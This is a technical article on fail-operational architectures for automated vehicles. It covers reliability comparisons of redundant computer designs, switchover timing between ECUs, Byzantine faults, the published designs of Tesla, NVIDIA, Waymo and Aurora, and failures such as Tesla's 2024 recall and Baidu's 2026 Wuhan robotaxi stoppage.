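| Rank | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Reliability | Long-run chance of ending safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Layered doer/checker | Three-channel vote, low or medium disagreement | AD-EYE |
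| Next | Kopetz's architecture | Layered doer/checker | Kopetz's architecture |
| Next | AD-EYE | AD-EYE | Three-channel vote, high disagreement |
| Next | Three-channel vote, medium disagreement | Kopetz's architecture | Layered doer/checker; three-channel vote, low or medium disagreement |
| Lowest | Three-channel vote, high disagreement | Three-channel vote, high disagreement | |

The safety column leaves out the three-channel vote with low disagreement, which starts ahead of Kopetz's architecture and later falls behind it. Designs that keep driving after a failure do well on reliability, but they leave more time for later failures to cause harm. The layered design therefore ranks first for safety up to 35,000 hours but near the bottom in the long run. Kopetz's architecture and AD-EYE avoid much of this risk because they stop early.

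These periods are far longer than a car's life, since 35,000 hours at 400 hours a year is almost 88 years without a repair. For a single drive, the stored manoeuvre is a different concern under the model's assumptions. In Kopetz's architecture, the monitor falls silent about 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and 15% of the stored manoeuvres that follow fail. This alone leads to the unsafe state about 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a hundred times the ASIL D rate. In the three-channel vote with high disagreement, disagreement between healthy channels leads to the unsafe state 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

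The layered design hands over to its backup layer when the primary's checker stops producing output, so this failure doesn't trigger the stored manoeuvre. This probably explains much of the design's safety advantage. A designer who prefers Kopetz's architecture might get a similar gain by letting the primary plan a controlled stop when the monitor is lost, though nothing would then check that plan.

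Drago and colleagues also varied the other assumptions. A better stored manoeuvre helped AD-EYE and Kopetz's architecture most. Assuming more wrong output made the layered design and the three-channel vote more likely to end unsafely, but it increased the mean time to failure of AD-EYE and Kopetz's architecture. A monitor that goes silent stops the car immediately, whereas one that gives wrong output may lead to a slower, controlled stop. Part of AD-EYE's increase arises because a faulty fallback can go undetected while the car drives on.

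### Why more common causes seemed to help

The mean time to failure also rose when a larger share of failures had a common cause. Drago and colleagues held the total failure rate λ of a complex unit fixed, so raising the common-cause share lowered the rate of independent failures.

Three complex units show the effect. If p is the independent share and common-cause events occur at a rate of (1 − p)λ, the first failure of any kind occurs at the rate

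$$3p\lambda + (1-p)\lambda = (1+2p)\lambda$$

With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour and a common-cause share of 5%, the rate of first failure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the first failure comes after about 34,500 hours on average. With a share of 20%, the rate falls to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 38,500 hours, because more of the units fail together rather than separately. A design that stops at the first failure therefore runs longer on average, even though events that disable several units at once are four times as frequent.

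Moving processors into one box adds shared causes of failure, such as a leaking housing, without making each processor's own faults any rarer. If each unit's independent failure rate stays at 10⁻⁵ per hour and common causes add 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the average time to the first failure falls from about 33,300 hours to 31,250.

Changing the common-cause share didn't change the order of the four designs by mean time to failure or the balance between safe and unsafe endings. But Drago and colleagues always gave all four designs the same share. They didn't test whether different shares would change the order, though three similar channels may well have more in common than a complex primary and a much simpler fallback. They also assumed that the simple units never fail from a common cause, and they didn't compare units in one box with units in several.

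Mean time to failure also does not distinguish a safe stop from a crash, and it is as misleading about short drives here as in the earlier comparison of 2oo3 with a single processor. With the study's middle values, the probability that two of the three voting channels fail independently during a ten-hour drive is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. A common cause is more than 500 times as likely to disable at least two of them in that time, with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

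## Communication, switchover and complexity between control units

Processors on one board can exchange results over short tracks, run from one clock and send their outputs to one voter. Using two ECUs in different parts of the car adds things that can fail. The ECUs need cables and network switches to communicate, and they have to synchronise their clocks, copy working data from the active ECU to its backup, and follow a rule for which ECU commands the steering and brakes.

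IEEE 802.1AS, the usual time protocol for Ethernet networks, takes the time from one master clock. According to *Performance Analysis for Deterministic System using Time Sensitive Network* (2024), it can't tolerate errors in that clock, though a newer version allows several masters. Comparing two masters can show that one is wrong but not which one, so identifying the faulty clock requires a third. If the first clock stops, one backup is enough. Kakade, Chou and Torcato (2022) simulated this case in *Vulnerability Analysis of Time Synchronization in Automotive Ethernet*.

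### How one ECU can disable the other

A software fault in one ECU can leave another without usable camera images when both send or receive data through the same network switch. Suppose ECU 2 receives 400 megabits of camera data per second through a switch, over a link that can carry 1,000. If a fault makes ECU 1 send ECU 2 another 1,000 megabits per second, the switch stores the excess at first, but a one-megabyte buffer fills in 20 milliseconds. The switch then has to discard more than a quarter of the packets. Because a camera image takes hundreds of packets, hardly any image arrives complete.

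A rate limit in the switch contains this failure. If the switch accepts no more than 50 megabits per second from ECU 1, the link to ECU 2 carries at most 450 megabits per second and the images get through. Giving camera data priority would also work, unless ECU 1 marks its own messages as urgent. A direct cable from the camera to ECU 2 is the most thorough measure. It needs an extra connection but keeps ECU 1's traffic away from the images.

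Wrong data are harder to stop than too much data. Suppose ECU 1 processes the radar signals for both ECUs to save a cable, and a memory fault makes it report a lorry 40 metres away as 80 metres away. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, protects messages with a checksum and a sequence counter, which expose corrupted, lost and repeated messages. The wrong distance would pass both checks because ECU 1 added the checksum and counter after the error. ECU 2 needs its own radar data, or at least a camera estimate to compare with the reported distance.

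A second network path protects against a cut cable or a failed switch. *Robust Safety for Autonomous Vehicles through Reconfigurable Networking* (2018) divides the time needed to change paths into detecting the failure, reconfiguring the network and resending lost packets. Sending every message over both paths avoids this delay but doubles the traffic. It also doesn't stop a flood of messages, which would then arrive over both paths.

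### When receivers get different messages

In a Byzantine fault, different receivers get different messages from one sender. The cause can be as simple as a worn transmitter whose voltage lies between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads a 0 and another a 1. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues give examples from real systems in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*.

Three ECUs aren't enough to tolerate one faulty ECU that can send conflicting messages. Suppose ECU A sends a command to ECUs B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "brake", but C reports "continue". B can't tell whether A sent two different commands or C's report is wrong. Since A may be healthy, B must brake whenever it sees these messages. By the same argument, C must continue if it received "continue" and B reports "brake". If A is faulty and sent both commands, B and C therefore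 do opposite things, although both are healthy.

With a fourth ECU, D, the healthy units can agree. B, C and D exchange the commands they received from A. If A is faulty, the other three end up with the same set of reports and can apply the same majority rule. If C is faulty instead, B and D each still have two correct reports against one. Dunham, in *PBFT*, gives the general rule as N > 3f, meaning that tolerating f such faults takes more than 3f participants, so tolerating one fault takes at least four.

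Few carmakers would pay for four driving computers. Fewer are enough if the designer can justify a stronger assumption:

- Two are enough if a failed ECU always falls silent.
- Three are enough if the network guarantees that every receiver gets the same message.
- Three are also enough if each ECU signs its messages with a key that the others can't forge. B and C can then compare A's signed commands, find the contradiction and both choose a safe stop. An ordinary checksum doesn't help, because any ECU can calculate one.

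Kopetz's driving architecture needs only three complex units. As Drago and colleagues describe, its two decision units send each command they receive back to the monitor, so the monitor can detect when the primary has sent them different versions. The decision units are assumed to fail only by going silent.

### Two ECUs in command

With two ECUs, a broken cable alone can cause a conflict. If the link between them fails while both still work, ECU 2 stops receiving heartbeat messages from ECU 1 and can't tell whether ECU 1 has failed. If ECU 2 takes over while ECU 1 is still working, the steering receives commands from both, perhaps to pass an obstacle on the left in one cycle and on the right in the next. If ECU 2 doesn't take over and ECU 1 has failed, neither ECU controls the vehicle.

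ECU 1 should therefore send its signs of life over two separate routes, and ECU 2 should take over only if it stops receiving them on both. ECU 2 could also cut ECU 1's power before taking over, but a faulty ECU 2 could then switch off a healthy ECU 1.

A third option is to select the channel at the receiver of the commands. In one of Schorn's designs, the vehicle control unit, which passes commands to the steering and brakes, uses the main computer's output whenever it is available and the backup's otherwise. A broken link between the two computers therefore causes no conflict. But the main computer must stop sending output when that output is wrong, or the vehicle control unit will keep using it. Schmid and colleagues require the logic that selects the channel to meet ASIL D and to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

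If neither ECU sends anything, Schorn proposes that the vehicle control unit brake while holding the last steering angle. This is a last resort, because the car may leave its lane before it stops. Braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 160 metres, and a car that had just entered a bend of one kilometre radius with its wheels still straight would end up about 13 metres to the side of its lane.

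### A switchover in milliseconds and metres

Schorn built a demonstrator from two identical ECUs made by TTTech. Each had a safety processor for monitoring and a faster processor that sent random data every 10 milliseconds in place of the driving software's output. The safety processors exchanged a counter, or heartbeat, every 10 milliseconds, and the backup took over after two missed heartbeats. Schorn then disconnected the active ECU from its power supply.

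In the recorded test, 60.4 milliseconds passed between the last message from the first ECU and the first message from the second. This is within the calculated range of 51.5 to 71.4 milliseconds. The exact delay depends on when the fault occurs and how the two ECUs' schedules line up. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 2.2 metres in 60.4 milliseconds.

The demonstrator had no steering or brakes, so the table adds an assumed 100 milliseconds for the actuator. The split between the first two rows is an estimate from Schorn's schedules.

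| Step | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and confirmation: two missed heartbeats | 10–20 ms | 0.4–0.7 m |
| Activation: software passes on the alarm and ECU 2 starts sending | 41–51 ms | 1.5–1.9 m |
| Actuator response (assumed) | 100 ms | 3.6 m |
| Total | 150–170 ms | 5.5–6.2 m |

Waiting 10 milliseconds for a second missed heartbeat is justified because it prevents most needless takeovers. If the network loses one heartbeat in a million, at 100 heartbeats per second, a backup that reacts to a single loss will take over needlessly about every three hours. If losses are independent, two in a row occur about once in 2.8 million hours. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so a designer might want to wait for a third.

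Most of the delay before the actuator responds comes from software. Each message passes through several tasks that run only once every 10 milliseconds, and Schorn concludes that application software isn't the best place for the switchover. The network is much faster. In a comparison of vehicle networks in EE World's *How are zonal architectures reshaping sensor redundancy strategies*, control messages arrived in less than 40 microseconds, during which a car at motorway speed moves about a millimetre.

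A second demonstrator shows how much dedicated hardware can save. Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues, in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, considered a car with an electric motor in each front wheel and an ECU for each motor. They placed a small triplicated circuit between each ECU and its motor. Every millisecond, the circuit sends the ECU a short calculation. If the result is late or wrong, the circuit signals the other ECU to control both motors and sends it the last saved state.

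Over 300 power interruptions, detection took at most 1.4 milliseconds and the takeover at most 3.2. The total is under 5 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at 130 km/h travels about 16 centimetres. This is far below the 50 to 100 milliseconds the application allows. However, the tests covered only an ECU that fails completely, not one that solves its test calculations correctly but controls the motor wrongly.

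The state in this test was only 256 bits, yet the messages needed for a takeover could fill 83% of a control cycle on the one-megabit bus. With twice the state, the messages would not have fitted in one cycle. A driving computer might track 200 objects with 100 bytes each, which would take at least 160 milliseconds to send over that bus, but only 0.16 milliseconds over gigabit Ethernet. The backup can avoid the transfer by tracking the objects with its own sensors, but its estimates may then differ slightly from the main unit's, and the car may jerk when the backup takes over.

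### Keeping a backup ready

A backup that runs all the time can take over quickly but uses power and computing capacity throughout the drive.

| Type | Before the failure | Delay at takeover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot standby | Runs fully, with current data | Tens of milliseconds | A second computer at full power |
| Warm standby | Runs at a lower update rate | Until its next full update | Part of that power, and an older plan |
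| Cold standby | Off, or loaded but not running | Start-up, possibly many seconds | A second computer, but little power |
| Restart on spare capacity | Other functions use the computer | Stopping those functions and starting the new one | Loss of less important functions |

*Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) chooses between hot and cold standby by comparing how long a function can be missing with how long recovery takes. Steering in the motorway bend described earlier can be missing for about a second. If a driving computer takes ten seconds to start, the car travels 360 metres in that time, so steering needs a hot standby. Route planning could wait ten seconds, so a cold standby would be enough.

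*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses warm standby for a path planner, which keeps running at a lower update rate. If such a planner updates only twice a second, a vehicle at 130 km/h may have travelled up to 18 metres since the latest plan.

Several ECUs can share one backup. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) describes a system in which a third ECU can replace either the braking or the steering ECU. This removes the need for a fourth ECU, but the third must hold both programs.

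The arrangement that needs the least spare computing capacity restarts critical functions on computers that normally run other functions. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated this for a mix of critical and non-critical functions. Compared with running every critical function twice, it cut the extra computing capacity needed for redundancy by 80%, and the critical functions were just as reliable. But when there were many critical functions, the mean time to failure of the non-critical functions fell by up to 55.6%, because they had to stop whenever a critical function needed their computing capacity.

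That trade-off is worthwhile if it means losing the navigation display while the car pulls over. But the designer still has to show that the restart is quick enough, which it often won't be in a driverless car.

The failed ECU may become a usable backup again after a restart. In Schorn's reliability model, restarting an ECU within an hour on average after a temporary fault raised the pair's mean time to failure from about 13,900 hours to 46,000. Restarting ten times faster added only 27 hours. The model assumes that the pair misses 10% of faults, and these missed faults cause about 90% of the remaining failures.

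### Paying for separation

A second ECU needs its own housing, board, cooling, connectors and power supply. If it draws 300 watts as a hot standby and the car averages 60 km/h, it uses 0.5 kWh per 100 km, about 3% of the total for an electric car that consumes 17 kWh over that distance. For this reason, Schorn doubts that pure hot standby will always be feasible.

Testing time can grow faster than the number of ECUs. If each ECU can run any of three software versions, two ECUs have nine possible combinations and four have 81. At two days of testing per combination, two ECUs take 18 days to test and four take 162. A manufacturer can forbid most combinations, but then an update that fails on one ECU may leave the car with a forbidden combination and unable to drive.

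The wiring depends on how the carmaker groups the ECUs. A domain architecture groups them by function, such as braking or entertainment, and a zonal architecture groups them by location in the car. EE World reports a calculation in which a car with 120 ECUs in ten zones needed 63.7% less cable than one with five domains. Other estimates of the weight saving are only 15 to 20%.

Adding redundancy changes how domain and zonal designs rank. Frigerio, Vermeulen and Goossens (2021), in *Automotive Architecture Topologies*, compared the two by cost, failure probability, cable length and the load on networks and processors, and added redundancy to selected parts. According to EE World's summary, a domain design with separate controllers then offered the best overall balance. The zonal designs still had shorter cables but put more traffic on the network. A failed zone controller can also disable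 several functions at once, so two cameras that back each other up should not connect to the same controller.

*Multi-Objective Optimization for Safety-Related Available E/E Architectures* (Gonzalez de Oliveira, Navet and Henkel, 2023) compared designs with two, three and four central computers for a car with Level 3 functions. Two of the three researchers work for the supplier Bosch. The two-computer design had the lowest costs for safety development, network and cabling. But fewer links carried its traffic, so messages had less slack before their deadlines.

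Three of the four equally weighted measures were costs, so the method favoured the cheapest design. A carmaker that expects to add many functions later might give slack more weight and prefer three computers. The study didn't include a single-computer design, which would have failed its redundancy requirement.

The number of possible designs is itself a problem. With three computers, there were about 10¹⁴ ways to distribute the functions, and checking them all at half a second each would take over a million years. Ruling out most of them based on Bosch's experience left about 17,000, which a program can check in less than two and a half hours, though a better design may be among those ruled out.

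### Paying for integration

One large computer avoids much of this communication but runs functions of very different importance, which engineers call mixed criticality. Suppose the path planner needs 30 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle. If a video application uses so much of the shared memory that the planner runs at half speed, the planner needs 60 milliseconds and misses every deadline. ISO 26262 therefore requires freedom from interference, which means a less important function must not cause a safety-related one to fail. The designer can reserve memory and processor time for the planner, but some of that capacity will go unused.

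These reservations don't help when the hardware fails. Obermaisser and Peti (2007) argue in *The Fault Assumptions in Distributed Integrated Architectures* for separate fault-containment boundaries for hardware and software faults. A bug in the video application should affect only that application, but a short circuit can stop everything on the computer. If the computer also runs the lights and door locks, a stranded car may have no lights and be hard to get out of.

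Spreading a function over several ECUs can, however, make it less reliable, because without a backup it stops when any one of them fails. In simulations by Weiss and colleagues, a function without a backup lasted almost four times as long when nearly all of it ran on one ECU as when it was spread over about four. The concentrated function even outlasted functions that had a complete backup but were spread over six or seven ECUs. A designer who chooses two ECUs should therefore give each channel its own ECU, containing everything that channel needs to drive or stop the car.

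## What manufacturers have built and what has failed in service

Tesla and NVIDIA put two driving chips on one board, where a single leak or short circuit could disable both. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, adds a second, specialised computer to take over if the main one fails. Waymo's robotaxis also have a backup computer, but Waymo has published little about how it separates the backup from the main computer.

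The table compares these four designs. Most of the information comes from the companies themselves. Independent evidence about the hardware seems to exist mainly for Tesla's computer.

| Design | Driving computers | What they share | What the backup can do | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 | Two identical SoCs | Board and cameras | Take over the driving | The driver, except in the Cybercab |
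| NVIDIA Hyperion | Two SoCs of one type | Board, sensors and type of operating system | Depends on the carmaker | Depends on the automation level |
| Waymo | A main and a secondary computer; two halves in the newest version | Cooling; the rest is unpublished | Stop safely; in the newest version, take over the driving | Nobody in the car |
| Aurora | A main computer and a specialised fallback | Unpublished | Drive on to a safe place | Nobody in a driverless truck |

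### Two chips on one board

Tesla's current driving computer, AI4, has two SoCs. They run the same tasks and check each other's results, and either can take over if the other has an error, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*, which repeats Tesla's own account. Tesla doesn't appear to have explained how the computer decides which chip to follow when both are running and their results differ.

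Outside evidence confirms the layout but not the takeover. SemiAnalysis, which analyses chips and computer hardware, found that Tesla had moved the infotainment processor from its own board in the previous generation to the board that holds the driving chips. A short circuit in the infotainment processor could therefore damage the driving chips.

A car can also have a second chip without having a working backup. Tesla's previous computer, HW3, contained two computers, each with its own processors, memory and storage. Teslarati reports that Tesla at first ran only one of them, so the driver had to take over if that one crashed.

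In January 2026, Tesla began shipping what looks like a three-chip version of its driving computer, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026). Tesla never announced this version, and Electrek reported earlier that part of the evidence is a hacker's analysis of Tesla's firmware. Three chips could run a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote. But Tesla may want the third chip only for larger neural networks, in which case the computer would have more parts that can fail and no vote.

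This matters most for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It already carries passengers in some US cities, and Tesla opened sales to selected customers in November, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April that the next chip, AI5, would not go into cars soon, so the Cybercab presumably uses a version of AI4. If water reached that board, the passengers could not steer or brake, and Tesla doesn't seem to have published an explanation of what would stop the car.

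NVIDIA's Hyperion is a reference platform of computers and sensors that carmakers can build into their own vehicles. It has two Thor SoCs on a single board and one set of sensors: 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one lidar. Both SoCs run NVIDIA's DriveOS operating system, so an error in DriveOS could affect both.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* describes using the same hardware for every level of automation from Level 2 to Level 4, with software updates unlocking the higher levels. If the board loses power, a Level 2 car can rely on its driver, but a Level 4 car needs something else that can stop it. A carmaker that later sells Level 4 as an update must therefore already have installed that backup.

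NVIDIA writes that the platform's redundant parts and safety mechanisms meet all the ASIL D requirements. In its specification sheet, NVIDIA calls the platform "ASIL-D capable", which is more cautious and probably more accurate, because the carmaker still has to show that the finished vehicle meets the standard. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how often both SoCs would fail together.

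Two SoCs also stop being full backups for each other if the carmaker uses the computing power of both. Each Thor can perform up to 1,000 trillion simple calculations per second. A driving program that needs 1,500 trillion per second could run on the pair but not on either SoC alone. If one SoC failed, the car would need a smaller program ready to run at once, perhaps one that can only pull the car over.

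### A separate backup computer

On its website, Waymo describes a secondary computer that runs all the time and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the primary system. But Waymo's August post, *A look under our trunk* (2026), compares the computer to "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit, with either taking over if the other has a fault.

The website and the August post may describe different generations of the car, since the website lists 29 cameras on Waymo's Jaguar and the post lists 13 on the latest system. If so, Waymo has moved from a backup that can only stop the car to one that can drive it. The newer system could still include a separate stopping computer that the post doesn't mention.

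It's also unclear how much one half can do alone. Waymo writes that the halves run "full parallel workloads", which could mean that both do the same work or that they divide it. If they divide it, the surviving half has to drop some tasks or run them more slowly. SiliconANGLE reports that much of the computing power comes from two custom chips. Waymo hasn't confirmed the obvious arrangement, one chip in each half, or published whether the halves sit on one board or run different software.

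The two halves do share the vehicle's liquid cooling. If the pump failed, both would heat up, though probably slowly enough for the car to detect the problem and pull over. A burst hose that sprayed coolant over both would leave much less time.

Waymo's cars also have backup systems outside the driving computer. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and there is a second braking system. Separate collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the car if the primary system doesn't respond. These systems could help when the main computer is running but has missed a pedestrian, if they don't depend on the same perception software. Waymo calls them independent but doesn't describe their sensors or software.

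Aurora's fallback differs more clearly from its main computer. FreightWaves' *Aurora freezes designs for autonomous hardware scaling* describes a specialised secondary computer that can take over if the primary system fails. Continental, the German supplier developing the production version with Aurora, says the truck can keep driving until it reaches a safe position. FreightWaves expects production to begin in 2027.

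Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* also lists redundant steering, braking, power management, energy storage and communication. The company prefers not to stop its trucks on the shoulder of a busy motorway. Where possible, the truck drives to a chosen stopping place on a side road. If that place is two miles away and the truck travels at 75 miles per hour, the remaining computer has to drive for about a minute and a half and manage the exit.

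Aurora's policy also covers temporary faults. If the fault clears before the truck reaches the stopping place, the truck continues its trip. If the truck has already stopped, a remote specialist may authorize it to continue, but no one has to intervene when the computer fails.

Aurora writes that its backups have "a very small risk" of failing together for the same reason. This is a claim about the beta factor, but Aurora gives no number and doesn't describe the analysis behind it, so an outsider can't tell whether "very small" means one failure in a hundred or one in 10,000.

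Suppliers have offered separate fallback computers for some time. *TTTech and Infineon reveal fail-operational electronic architecture* (Butcher, 2021) describes a concept for Levels 3 and 4 in which a fallback in a separate ECU takes over from the doer within milliseconds. TTTech Auto and Infineon developed it in a European research project and proposed building it from standard chips, so a carmaker could add a second ECU without designing its own chips.

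### What has failed

The table classifies five problems from late 2024 to July 2026. Only the first was certainly a failure of a car's computer hardware.

| Problem | Reported cause | Type | Would a second ECU have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla computers, late 2024 | Start-up software, certain hardware and cold | Common cause, with a cascade on the board | Yes, if it started up differently |
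| Waymo stoppage, San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut that disabled traffic lights | Common cause outside the cars | No |
| Baidu stoppage, Wuhan, March 2026 | Unconfirmed; possibly a lost cloud connection | Common cause across the fleet | Probably not |
| Waymo cars and flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | Driving software | Common cause in the design | Only with different rules for flooding |
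| Waymo cars and motorway roadworks, recall of July 2026 | Driving software | Common cause in the design | Only with different rules or perception |

In November 2024, Tesla noticed that it was replacing more car computers than usual because of short circuits. Its filing with the US road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (NHTSA, 2025), attributes the problem to a combination of software, hardware and cold weather. When a car powered up, current could flow backwards and short the computer's primary power component, its secondary one or both.

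The recall covered 239,382 cars, and Tesla estimated that 2% of them, or about 4,800, had the defect. By 30 December it knew of 887 warranty claims but no crashes or injuries. Tesla changed the power-up sequence with a software update and offered new computers to owners whose cars had already reported a short.

Tesla named only one lost function, the rear-view camera, whose failure breaks a US rule on rear visibility. It didn't say whether the driving chips also stopped, or whether the primary and secondary power components each supply one chip. If they do, losing both would have defeated the redundancy.

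The failure was a cascade. A badly timed start-up caused a reverse current, which shorted a power component and disabled the camera. In cars where both power components failed, it was also a common-cause failure. The case doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between random hardware failures and systematic errors, because a software error destroyed hardware. Counting the 887 claims as ordinary wear would overestimate how often these parts wear out.

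A second ECU of the same design might not have helped much. If each ECU independently had a 2% chance of the defect, both would have had it in about 96 of the 239,382 cars. But both would have run the same start-up software on the same cold mornings, so the real number would probably have been higher. An ECU with a different power supply or start-up sequence would have been a better backup. Because the damage happened at start-up, a car that tests both computers after powering up can detect it before setting off.

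Tesla later narrowed the repair. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received in January 2025, Tesla also promised new computers for cars exposed to stress that might lead to a short. In the April version, it dropped this promise and relied on alerts the cars had sent. Any stressed parts still in use could fail later.

The largest failure of a driverless service in the table began in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic and blocked roads, and some passengers were stranded on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more and that the police blamed a "system failure".

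Independent computer faults can't explain 100 cars failing in one evening. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars. If each car had 10⁻⁵ serious faults per hour, a fleet of 1,000 would have about one every 100 hours.

Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). iFeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop in the lane. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network failure, which fits this explanation. But only about a tenth of the fleet reportedly stopped, and a complete loss of the cloud service should have stopped more cars, unless many were parked or went uncounted.

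The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with their hazard lights flashing (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). If iFeng is right, their driving computers were probably working and did what Baidu had programmed them to do. A second ECU with the same rule would have stopped the car in the same place. The cars needed a rule that let them continue to the roadside using only their own sensors. According to iFeng, a draft Chinese standard completed in June requires a car to handle a lost connection by itself instead of relying on remote staff.

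China stopped issuing new Level 4 licences after the stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that authorisations had resumed. By August, passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars again. The failure injured nobody but kept the fleet off Wuhan's roads for four months, a loss of service that hardware reliability calculations don't include.

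Tech Brew (2026) counted Wuhan as the second mass failure of robotaxis in under four months and blamed their dependence on central cloud systems. The earlier one was presumably in San Francisco, where that explanation fits less well. According to an industry insider cited by FintecDaily, a power cut there disabled the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars responded by stopping where they were. Every car met the same unusual situation and applied the same rule, so additional computers in each car would have made the same decision.

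Waymo's two recalls of 2026 also involved driving decisions. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another sensor would not have solved the problem, because the car had detected the danger. A backup that waits for the main computer to fail would not have helped either, because the main computer was running normally. A checker could have stopped the car, but only if it had a rule about flooded lanes.

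The second recall covers cars that might enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the car may either fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A backup with different perception might help with the first problem, but the second calls for a different planning rule.

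### What the public record leaves out

None of the five problems was an independent failure of one processor, but such failures aren't necessarily rare. When one chip fails and another takes over, the passengers may notice nothing and the company has no reason to announce it, whereas a hundred robotaxis blocking a ring road make the news within hours. Common-cause failures are therefore overrepresented in the public record.

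The missing switchovers also make it impossible to calculate a beta factor (β). Suppose ten cars in a fleet lose both of their computers, which makes 20 failed computers. β is 2% if another 980 computers failed and their partners took over, but 10% if only 180 did, and the public would see the same ten stranded cars either way.

The Tesla recall comes closest to providing the necessary data, though it covers only one defect in one kind of computer. Tesla reported shorts in the primary "and/or" the secondary power component but did not count how often both failed. If 87 of the 887 claims involved both components and the rest involved one, then 174 of the 974 failed components, or 18%, failed together. If only nine claims involved both, the share would be 2%.

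California has some of the most detailed reporting rules, but they largely miss successful switchovers too. Under the old rules, companies reported when a safety driver took control during testing. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), services with a deployment permit didn't have to report such events, and test vehicles covered more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025.

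Under rules that took effect in April 2026, California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires reports of system failures during testing with a driver, and of failures in Level 3 cars on sale when the user takes over. The DMV's explanation of the rules confirms that failures in test vehicles must be reported only when the test driver steps in. Driverless services must instead report collisions, miles and immobilised vehicles. No category covers the failure of a robotaxi's first computer if the second completes the trip.

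A gentle emergency stop can also go unrecorded. During testing, companies must report braking harder than 5 m/s² if it lasts at least half a second and meets certain other conditions. A car that stops at 4 m/s², the limit in the UN rule for automated lane-keeping, would therefore appear in the data only if it counted as immobilised or had a collision.

Makers of privately owned cars may also leave out the date, time and place of each failure. Without these, an analyst can't distinguish 100 cars that stopped together from 100 that stopped on different days. Baidu's cars had covered more than 240 million driverless kilometres by mid-2026, according to FintecDaily. At 30 km/h, that is about eight million hours. The Wuhan stoppage alone would give a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if counted as 100 separate failures, but 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ if counted as one event.

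Even the largest fleets have driven too little to confirm the ASIL D target. Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about ten million hours, or about a thirtieth of the 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours needed. Waymo also hasn't published whether any car has lost both computers.

Those miles also come from more than one generation of hardware. Tesla is also changing its computer quickly, with the three-chip version in 2026 and AI4 Plus, which has twice the memory, planned for 2027. Each new board can remove some common causes of failure and introduce others, so an analyst can't simply add its operating hours to the previous board's.
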